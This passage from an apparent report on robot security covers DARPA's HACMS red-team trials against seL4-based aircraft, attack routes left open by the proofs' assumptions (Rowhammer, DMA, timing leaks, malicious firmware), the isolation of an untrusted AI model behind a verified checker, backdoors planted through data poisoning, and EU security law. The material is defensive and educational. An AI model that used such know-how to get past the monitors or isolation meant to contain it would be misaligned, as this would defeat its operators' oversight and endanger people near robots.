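The best evidence that outsiders can't always get in comes from military aircraft. From 2012 to 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and a full-sized uncrewed helicopter, and proved mathematically that critical parts could not fail in certain ways. Professional hackers who had taken over both aircraft before the redesign failed to do so afterwards, even when the engineers gave them full control of part of an onboard computer.

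### Proving that a program works for every input

Formal verification needs a precise statement of what a program must do, called the specification, and a proof that the program does it for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof.

Suppose a program receives a requested speed and a speed limit, and its specification is that the speed it sends to the motors never exceeds the limit. The program sends the limit if the request is above it, and otherwise sends the request. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 quintillion possible combinations, so a computer that tested a billion per second would need almost 600 years to test them all. A proof needs to cover only two cases. If the request is above the limit, the output equals the limit. If it isn't, the output equals the request, which is no higher than the limit. The output therefore never exceeds the limit for any combination.

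This program is still dangerous. A requested speed of minus 5,000 is below the limit, so the robot would race backwards. The proof is correct, but the specification should have limited the speed in both directions.

### How seL4 keeps programs apart

The aircraft relied on seL4, a formally verified kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has unrestricted control of the computer. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and a flaw in almost any of them might let an attacker take over the whole machine. seL4 has about 10,000 lines, and ordinary programs with fewer privileges handle jobs such as running the camera.

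The developers of seL4 proved that its code does only what its specification allows. They also proved that the specification keeps programs apart, so the code does too. For some processors, a further proof covers the machine code that runs.

A program on seL4 can use something outside its own memory only if it has a "capability" for it. A capability is a reference combined with permissions, such as permission to send messages to one other program. The kernel stores the capabilities, so a program can't forge one. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article on the project, the proofs show that no program can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it, or change data it has no permission to change.

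On the quadcopter, the camera software and the Wi-Fi link ran on Linux in a sealed-off part of the computer, called a partition. A separate program held the secret keys and checked every command from the ground. Only this program could pass commands to the computer that flew the aircraft. The engineers didn't have to trust Linux, because someone who hijacked the camera software could send messages to the separate program but could not read its keys or bypass it.

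Boeing's engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, although they were not specialists in formal proof. They first ran the existing software unchanged on top of seL4. This step added no security by itself. They then split the software into partitions and finally rewrote the critical ones.

### Six weeks to break in

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the programme for DARPA, report in *The HACMS program* that the hackers, known as the Red Team, had all the design documents and source code, and six weeks for each attempt. The team did not have physical access.

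Before the redesign, the Red Team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. In 2013 the team also gained enough access to the helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the engineers started with the quadcopter and rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. They proved that it would ignore any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that every valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The new version could not yet do everything the old one did, as only about 80% of its GPS route-following worked. The Red Team tried to break into it for six weeks and failed.

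For the next round, the engineers added the Linux partition with unverified camera software, because few real systems consist only of new code. They gave the Red Team root access to this partition on both aircraft. In one test, the team attacked from the partition while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera software, but the aircraft kept flying normally. After six weeks, the team had not escaped from the partition on either aircraft or broken in from outside.

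In February 2017 the Little Bird flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight. In 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacker conference and invited people to steal it. No one succeeded, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors*.

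Failed attacks alone would be only modest evidence of security. Laflamme worked on the Unitree G1 for about three months, twice as long as the Red Team had for each attempt. The proofs make the case much stronger because they also rule out attacks that the Red Team didn't think of.

### What the Red Team still found

DARPA writes that nobody has successfully hacked the system "to this day". The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), reports an "unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but also vulnerabilities that remained in the vehicles when the programme ended.

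Some of these came from specifications that did not match what the designers wanted. Fisher and colleagues report that the helicopter's code for a geofence, software that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area, had been proved correct. Yet the Red Team found a way to violate the geofence on one of the aircraft. They could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had used a poor model of how quickly it could brake.

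The final vehicles also had flaws in their communications, which the programme had largely excluded from its scope early on. Draper Laboratory warns that non-experts may misunderstand what a tool has proved and think they are better protected than they are.

DARPA's statement is therefore fair if "hacked" means that an outsider took over the flight controls or escaped from the camera's partition, but too strong if the statement is taken to mean that the attackers found nothing.

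### Attacks that the assumptions leave open

A proof about software holds only if its assumptions are true. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the seL4 proofs, and most of them suggest a possible attack.

The kernel's proof applies only if the hardware works correctly and nobody has tampered with it. Some memory chips have a weakness called Rowhammer, which lets a program change data in one row of memory by reading the next row often enough. A hijacked camera program might use this to alter the kernel's data without permission to write there. Someone with physical access could replace the computer.

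Devices such as cameras and network cards can often write to memory without going through the processor. The proof assumes that they don't misuse this ability. A camera that a supplier has tampered with could overwrite the kernel, unless the computer has separate hardware that restricts which memory the camera can reach.

The proof also assumes the kernel has loaded correctly, and it doesn't cover about 1,200 lines of start-up code. An attacker who gets a robot to accept malicious firmware can replace the kernel before any of its protections apply. A robot running seL4 would still be easy to take over if its update system were as weak as Unitree's.

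The proof that secrets don't leak between programs does not cover timing. A program in the camera's partition could measure how long its own memory operations take and use small delays to work out part of a key that another program is using. This would not let it change anything directly, but a stolen key could help with another attack.

Two more attacks are possible even if the computer behaves perfectly. Someone who steals the operator's key can send commands that the aircraft will accept, because the proof covers authenticated messages regardless of who holds the key. Jamming still works because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, the proof about valid messages covers only those that reach the aircraft.

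There is good evidence that flaws in verified software are concentrated in the parts its proof does not cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code since the main proof was completed in 2009, but that people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The foundation promotes seL4, but outside researchers found the same pattern in CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code). In 2011, they reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, and those in CompCert were all in parts its proof did not cover.

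The version of the kernel also matters, because versions of seL4 that use several processor cores at once have had defects, and the foundation counts them as unverified. A robot that runs a large AI model will almost certainly have a multicore processor. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 does not give a developer a verified kernel, and that even a verified kernel isolates programs only if the developer sets up the system correctly.

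### Why an AI model is hard to prove

The HACMS engineers didn't try to prove that the camera software interpreted its pictures correctly. Proving this for a modern robot's AI model would be even harder.

A proof needs a precise specification, and nobody knows how to write one for "don't cut a person's hand". It would have to define which possible camera images contain a hand, in any light and from any angle. Developers train a model on examples because they can't write that definition.

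A model's structure also makes proof difficult. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert translates a program in more than ten separate steps, so its developers could prove each step by itself. In a trained neural network, billions of numbers contribute to each result, and there are few boundaries at which to divide the proof. Researchers can prove narrow statements about small networks, for example that slightly brightening a particular picture won't change the answer. Such statements are much weaker than a proof that a robot is safe in a kitchen, or that its model has no hidden trigger.

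A more practical approach is to treat the AI model as untrusted, like the helicopter's camera. The model runs in its own partition, and a small verified program checks its commands against limits on speed, force or location. Like the safety board in Universal Robots' arms, this program can't prevent harm from commands that stay within those limits.

### What a proof costs

Designing and writing seL4 took about two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11, according to Fisher and colleagues. The team spent a further nine person-years on its methods and tools. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) gives roughly 200,000, probably because it counts fewer of the proofs. Few people could do this work. One estimate from 2006 put the number of experts worldwide at under 5,000.

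Later projects can reuse the kernel and its proof. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* argues that developers can now build a secure system on seL4 for less than traditional testing would cost, but it gives no cost figures for the helicopter to support this.

AI has made proofs much easier to produce in the past year. In November 2025, *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) presented an AI agent that proved 30.9% of a set of lemmas (intermediate steps in a proof) taken from test programs. In July 2026, Kan reported in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) that a system built on Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for proofs about programs that share memory. These two sets of lemmas are not comparable, but Kan also tested the system on a set of 318 that earlier AI provers had tried. It proved all of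 them, while the earlier provers had proved barely one in eight. However, people had already stated and proved the lemmas in Iris, so the AI did not have to decide what was worth proving.

Google DeepMind went further in November with Signal, the encrypted messaging app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof to show that Signal's existing code has key security properties, down to the machine code. The work took four weeks. DeepMind's researchers say such a task normally takes expert teams years, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). When the team put two old bugs back into the code, the system proved in both cases that the altered code was insecure.

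This proof covers only a small program for one-to-one messages and excludes the generation of secret keys, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The flaw in Infineon's certified chips was in key generation. The proof also rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, more than twice the length of seL4's code. If one of those lines is wrong, the computer may accept a proof of the wrong statement.

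Human experts reviewed every specification for Signal, and that review is now harder to speed up than the proofs. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that several companies hope to verify software in hours or days, but someone still has to define how it should behave. With today's AI, the HACMS engineers could have finished their proofs much sooner and still made the mistake about the ground vehicle's brakes.

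### Where verified software is in use

DARPA reports that it has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. The seL4 Foundation's examples include a commercial voice system that air traffic controllers use to talk to pilots. The foundation also shows a picture of an ONVO car from the Chinese maker NIO, but doesn't explain what seL4 does in it. None of its named examples is a home robot, a humanoid or a factory arm, although the foundation says that many uses of seL4 are not public.

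DARPA has also started a programme called PROVERS to make these methods usable by ordinary software developers in the defence industry, according to Collins Aerospace (2024).

### What proof would have changed for other robots

HACMS shows that engineers can rule out whole classes of attack on some components if the stated assumptions hold. How much this would have helped in the earlier cases depends on where each flaw was.

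The helicopter's design would have helped the Unitree G1 a lot. The program that sets up the Wi-Fi would have run in its own partition. A malicious network name could still have hijacked that program, but the intruder could not have reached the motors from there.

Isolation would have given Universal Robots' arms less protection. Their Dashboard Server starts and stops the arm's programs, so an intruder who hijacks it can do the same. To prevent this, the engineers would also have had to prove that the robot ignores unauthenticated messages, as the quadcopter's proof did. Such a proof would also have prevented strangers without a valid key from using the Vision 60's emergency stop.

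Verifying the robot's software would not have helped owners of the DJI Romo, because the flaw was on DJI's servers. DJI could have had the servers' software verified too, but this would have revealed the flaw only if the specification required each customer's messages to be kept from other customers. A company that thought to include that requirement would probably have remembered to add the check to its servers anyway.

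Software updates are also easier to handle with proofs than with laboratory certificates. When the software changes, a computer can check the old proof against the new code and show the developers which parts no longer hold.

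## European law on robot security after sale

Engineers can recheck a proof when software changes, but most robots have no proof. Their owners depend on the maker to repair flaws after the sale, and most makers have been free to decide how much to repair. Two European laws limit that freedom. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes manufacturers responsible for the security of connected products for years after selling them. The new Machinery Regulation requires makers to protect a machine's safety functions against both faults and deliberate interference.

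### What applies in December 2026

Only a small part of the Cyber Resilience Act applies so far. The Act requires manufacturers to report attacks on their products, but not yet to build secure products or repair them.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: rules for the outside bodies that will assess some products |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
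| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including its security requirements |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: all remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation: deadline for new requirements on AI that performs safety functions |

The Machinery Regulation originally gave 14 January 2027 as its starting date. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, lists a correction to 20 January. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups argued for a longer delay. According to IBF Solutions, they wanted the security requirements to start on 11 December 2027, together with the Cyber Resilience Act.

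They did not get it. The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026, but the amendment, reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, changes only the rules for AI. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published after the amendment, still gives 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation starts to apply.

One of the DJI Romo's certificates relates to the EU's cybersecurity rules for radio equipment. The EU will withdraw those rules on 11 December 2027, according to Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs*.

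### Which robots need an outside assessment

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. It exempts cars and medical devices, which have their own rules, and products developed exclusively for defence.

By default, the manufacturer assesses its own product, and no one outside the company has to check its work before the sale. The manufacturer analyses the risks, tests the product, compiles the technical documents, signs an EU declaration of conformity and then attaches the CE mark.

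Stricter rules apply to products listed as "important" or "critical". Important products in class I include operating systems, routers, smart door locks, and internet-connected toys that talk or film. Makers can assess these products themselves only if they fully apply recognised standards or hold a suitable European certificate. Otherwise, they need an outside body to assess them. Class II, which includes firewalls and tamper-resistant chips, always requires outside involvement. For critical products such as smartcards, the European Commission can make a European security certificate compulsory. Until it does, the class II rules apply.

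Neither list mentions robots. Containing an operating system doesn't make a robot an important product, because the classification depends on a product's core function. A talking toy robot may therefore need a stricter assessment than a humanoid or a factory arm that can fracture a skull, which is hard to justify by the physical danger. The Commission can add robots to the list of important products, normally with at least 12 months' notice.

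The standards that would let makers of class I products assess themselves are also late. *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, reports a proposed two-month delay, with no change to the legal deadlines. If a standard isn't ready in time, makers of the products it covers will need an assessment by an outside body or a European certificate.

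Unlike many of the certificates in the earlier cases, the Act covers the maker's cloud service if the product needs it for one of its functions. Its introduction gives the example of a service for controlling smart home devices remotely. DJI's message broker and the Unitree server that decrypted robots' keys would probably both count. Makers would then have to assess the server along with the robot, though they could still forget to check which customer owns which robot.

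Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the Commission published in July, reports that servers used only to distribute security updates don't count as part of the product. But the Act separately requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely.

### Free repairs for at least five years

Under the Act, a manufacturer must set a support period during which it deals with vulnerabilities in the product. The period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Industrial equipment often lasts much longer, so five years would probably be too short for a factory robot arm. Before paying, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

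During this period, the manufacturer must test the product regularly, repair vulnerabilities "without delay" and supply security updates free of charge, unless it has agreed otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Where technically feasible, it must keep security updates separate from new features, so that owners don't have to accept a redesigned app to get a security fix. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years. According to Orrick, the manufacturer must also consider whether new threats require new tests, not just repeat the same ones.

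The manufacturer also needs a contact point for vulnerability reports and a policy for handling them. Hypershell, the exoskeleton maker, told researchers it was not pursuing outside reports. It could not keep that position for exoskeletons it puts on the EU market after 11 December 2027.

The Act requires repairs "without delay" but sets no deadline in days. SharkNinja took more than four months to repair its cloud service after a researcher first contacted it. A national authority would have to decide whether that was too long. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

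Consumer products should normally install security updates automatically and let owners turn this off. Industrial products don't have to, because an unexpected update could stop a production line. A factory robot arm may therefore remain vulnerable long after its maker has released a fix.

### What a maker has to report

The maker must report any attack that exploits a vulnerability in the product and any severe incident that affects the product's security. A severe incident could be an attacker inserting malicious code into the maker's update system.

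A manufacturer that becomes aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a repair or another protective measure becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due one month after the fuller notification.

These reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a website that ENISA opened on 11 September. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), the first version doesn't accept voluntary reports from researchers. But the Act allows anyone to notify ENISA or a national team.

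Manufacturers don't have to report a serious vulnerability if there is no evidence that a malicious person has used it, as Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains. The reporting duty would therefore have covered the attacks in which people shouted abuse through Ecovacs vacuums, but not Azdoufal's access to the Romos or Laflamme's demonstrations on the Unitree G1. The low number of known attacks on robots may become easier to interpret once ENISA has a few years of reports, but those reports will contain little about flaws that only researchers have found.

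Manufacturers must also tell affected users about the attack and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. If a manufacturer doesn't do this in time, the national team can warn users. An EU customer in Daniel Swenson's position, who says nobody at Ecovacs told him about its PIN flaw, would now have a stronger claim to that information.

The time limit for reporting an attack begins only when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that one has happened. A company could try to delay its report by refusing to believe its customers. The Commission's guidance allows an initial assessment but requires the company to do it as soon as possible, and a customer's complaint may be enough to make the company aware of an attack.

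A central record of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers. The Act therefore restricts who can see this information and lets the national team delay passing on a report if sharing it more widely would be too dangerous.

### Protecting safety functions from attackers

The Cyber Resilience Act covers data theft as well as dangerous movements. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, addresses people's safety. It applies to factory arms but generally not to household appliances such as robot vacuums.

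The EU Machinery Regulation's section on "protection against corruption" requires that connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that the machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes. The machine must also record changes to this software, whether authorised or not. A separate section requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

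A maker would struggle to argue that it had met these requirements if, after 20 January 2027, it sold a robot with the emergency-stop flaw in Mobile Industrial Robots' machines or the remote-command fault in Universal Robots' arms.

Most makers of robot arms can assess their own products under this law too. But Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) explains that an outside body must examine machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour that perform safety functions. A vision system that learns to recognise people and stops the arm when they come close could qualify. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that stops learning before the sale. AI that only chooses which object to pick up doesn't perform a safety function, so the planner that directed an arm to cut a model hand might not need outside examination.

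The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. If a high-risk system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, then according to that law's introduction, its maker should consider data poisoning, which is one way to plant a backdoor. The maker therefore can't leave the model out of its risk assessment, though this doesn't make a hidden trigger easy to find.

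### How the robot safety standard treats security

A law that requires makers to protect safety software "adequately" leaves them to decide much of what that means. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 is more specific. It adds security to the method safety engineers already use, so when they identify how the robot could injure someone, they must also consider deliberate interference as a possible cause.

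For example, a robot might hit a worker too hard if its speed limit is set too high. Under the older approach, an engineer would ask how a broken sensor or faulty circuit could cause this. Now the engineer must also consider whether someone on the network could raise the limit, and who has permission to change it.

The standard covers security only where it affects safety. It applies if an outsider can change the robot's speed limit, but not if the outsider can only copy the factory's programs. A maker that follows the standard may therefore still need to do more to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act.

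Following a standard is voluntary, but if the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. Work on prEN 50742, a separate European standard for the Machinery Regulation's requirement on protection against corruption, has been late, which was one reason the industry groups asked for more time.

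### When a software change needs a new assessment

Both laws require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but they define it differently.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a change is substantial if it affects whether the product meets the security requirements, or if it changes the purpose the maker assessed the product for. A security update that only reduces risk doesn't count, so the Act avoids the problem that patches cause under Common Criteria. Small changes such as a new menu language don't normally count either. A new feature might count, because it can give attackers another way in. The maker can't avoid a new assessment by including the feature in a security update.

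The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower. It covers only physical or digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also make it necessary to add protective devices that require changes to the machine's safety control system, or to take extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose a factory installs another company's software so that an arm can move faster than its maker planned. If the factory must then add a laser scanner and connect it to the safety controls, the change is substantial, so the factory legally becomes the manufacturer and must carry out a new assessment. Installing the arm maker's ordinary security patch, which creates no new hazard, doesn't require a new assessment.

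### One robot arm under both laws

A manufacturer sells a robot arm in March 2028 to an integrator, who installs it in a German factory. In March 2030, a researcher finds that outsiders can control the arm over the network.

By the time of sale, the manufacturer should have assessed the arm under the Cyber Resilience Act and signed a declaration of conformity. The Machinery Regulation usually treats an arm without a gripper or a particular task as partly completed machinery, so the manufacturer also supplies a declaration of incorporation and instructions for installing the arm safely. The integrator assesses the finished installation and signs its machinery declaration of conformity.

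If nobody has attacked an arm, the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply. The manufacturer must still repair the flaw without delay, send its customers a free update and publish information about the flaw once the update is available. If the flaw is in another company's component, the manufacturer must also inform that company. If the flaw puts the arm in breach of the machinery requirements and endangers people, the manufacturer must also inform the national authorities immediately. An integrator that learns of the same problem in its installation has a similar duty.

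If the manufacturer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 4 March 2030 that someone has used the flaw in an attack, its early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and its fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it releases a patch on 20 March, its final report is due by 3 April. It must also warn the affected customers, and shouldn't wait for the patch if customers can protect themselves by disconnecting the arm.

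The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't require the factory to install the patch. But employers have separate legal duties to keep work equipment safe, so a factory that ignored the warning would face legal as well as physical risks. If the patch changes the safety software, the machine's records must show for five years which version the factory installed.

The original declaration of conformity normally remains valid. The Act requires manufacturers to sell products without *known* exploitable vulnerabilities, and nobody knew about this one in 2028. The patch only reduces risk, so it doesn't require a new conformity assessment, but the manufacturer must still keep its risk assessment and technical documents up to date.

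If the manufacturer knew about the flaw in 2028, however, or if the arm never had the access controls that the Act requires, the declaration was wrong from the start and the manufacturer is responsible for it. If the manufacturer refuses to repair the arm, an authority can order it to act and can have the product withdrawn from sale or recalled. If the manufacturer uses the update to add remote control over the internet, which it had not foreseen in its original assessment, it will probably need a new assessment and an updated declaration.

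### Stricter rules for cars, voluntary ones in America

Cars have had a stricter system for several years. UN Regulation 155, which the EU applies to all new cars, requires a manufacturer to have a security management system covering development, production and vehicles already on the road. A government authority or its technical service examines the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority must also approve each type of vehicle, and the manufacturer must report on its security monitoring at least once a year.

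The system for cars combines a process certificate with a check of the product, and outside assessors carry out both. Teradyne Robotics' security certificate covers only the process. The car system suits an industry with fairly few, large companies that are used to government approval, but it would be a heavy burden for a start-up selling a few hundred robots.

The United States relies much more on voluntary measures for consumer devices. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission approved the US Cyber Trust Mark, a security label for wireless consumer products. The label can help buyers who look for it, but companies can sell robots without it, and those with the weakest security have the least reason to apply. Some American rules are compulsory, such as those for medical devices, and authorities can act against companies that mislead their customers. But the US has no general federal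 equivalent of the EU's duty to support a connected product for five years.

### Objections to the European approach

Self-assessment leaves the first decision to the company that profits from the sale. The main safeguard is that authorities can check afterwards. They can demand the technical documents, buy products under a false identity to test them, and order repairs or recalls. These checks work only if authorities have enough skilled staff, and nobody can yet know how often they will test robots. Outside assessment is no guarantee either, since three testing companies had assessed the Romo. It would be most useful for robots that can seriously injure people, so their absence from the list of important products is a weakness.

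Robots already in use get much less protection. The duty to report attacks covers them, but the duty to repair them applies only if someone substantially modifies them after 11 December 2027. Even then, according to Orrick, the Commission's guidance does not require the whole product to meet the new rules. The date applies to each robot, not to the model. A vacuum that first enters the EU market on 10 December 2027 has no guaranteed support period, while an identical one that arrives two days later does. The argument for this rule is that some old hardware can't run secure software, and its maker could not have planned for the new duties. That is a good reason not to require a redesign, but a weaker reason to excuse makers from adding a missing check on a server, which they can do without touching the robots.

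A support period gives owners little protection if the manufacturer goes out of business. The manufacturer must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes, but nobody has to take over the security fixes. The Act's introduction suggests that manufacturers consider releasing their source code when support ends so that others can continue the work. They don't have to, and a bankrupt company may not have the staff or the legal right to do it. A hospital or factory can protect itself better by negotiating access to the code before it buys the robots. Households can't negotiate such terms, so they are safer with a robot that still works without the manufacturer's servers.

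ERT (2026), which represents the leaders of large European companies, says that disproportionate obligations in this and other digital laws put those companies at a disadvantage. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) argues that differing deadlines make companies file premature reports when they should be fixing incidents. It calls for a common 72-hour deadline that starts only once a company has confirmed the incident. The EU's "reasonable certainty" rule partly addresses these complaints, and the law firm Taylor Wessing describes a proposal to let companies report under six European laws through one entry point.

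The burden is heavier for small firms, which may not have a full-time security engineer. The Act offers them simplified documents, lower assessment fees and help from national authorities. Micro and small enterprises are also exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still repair their robots. This will make some cheap robots more expensive and may keep a few off the market. But a shared password in a small company's robot lawnmower is as useful to an attacker as one in a large company's, and the owner is no better able to fix it.
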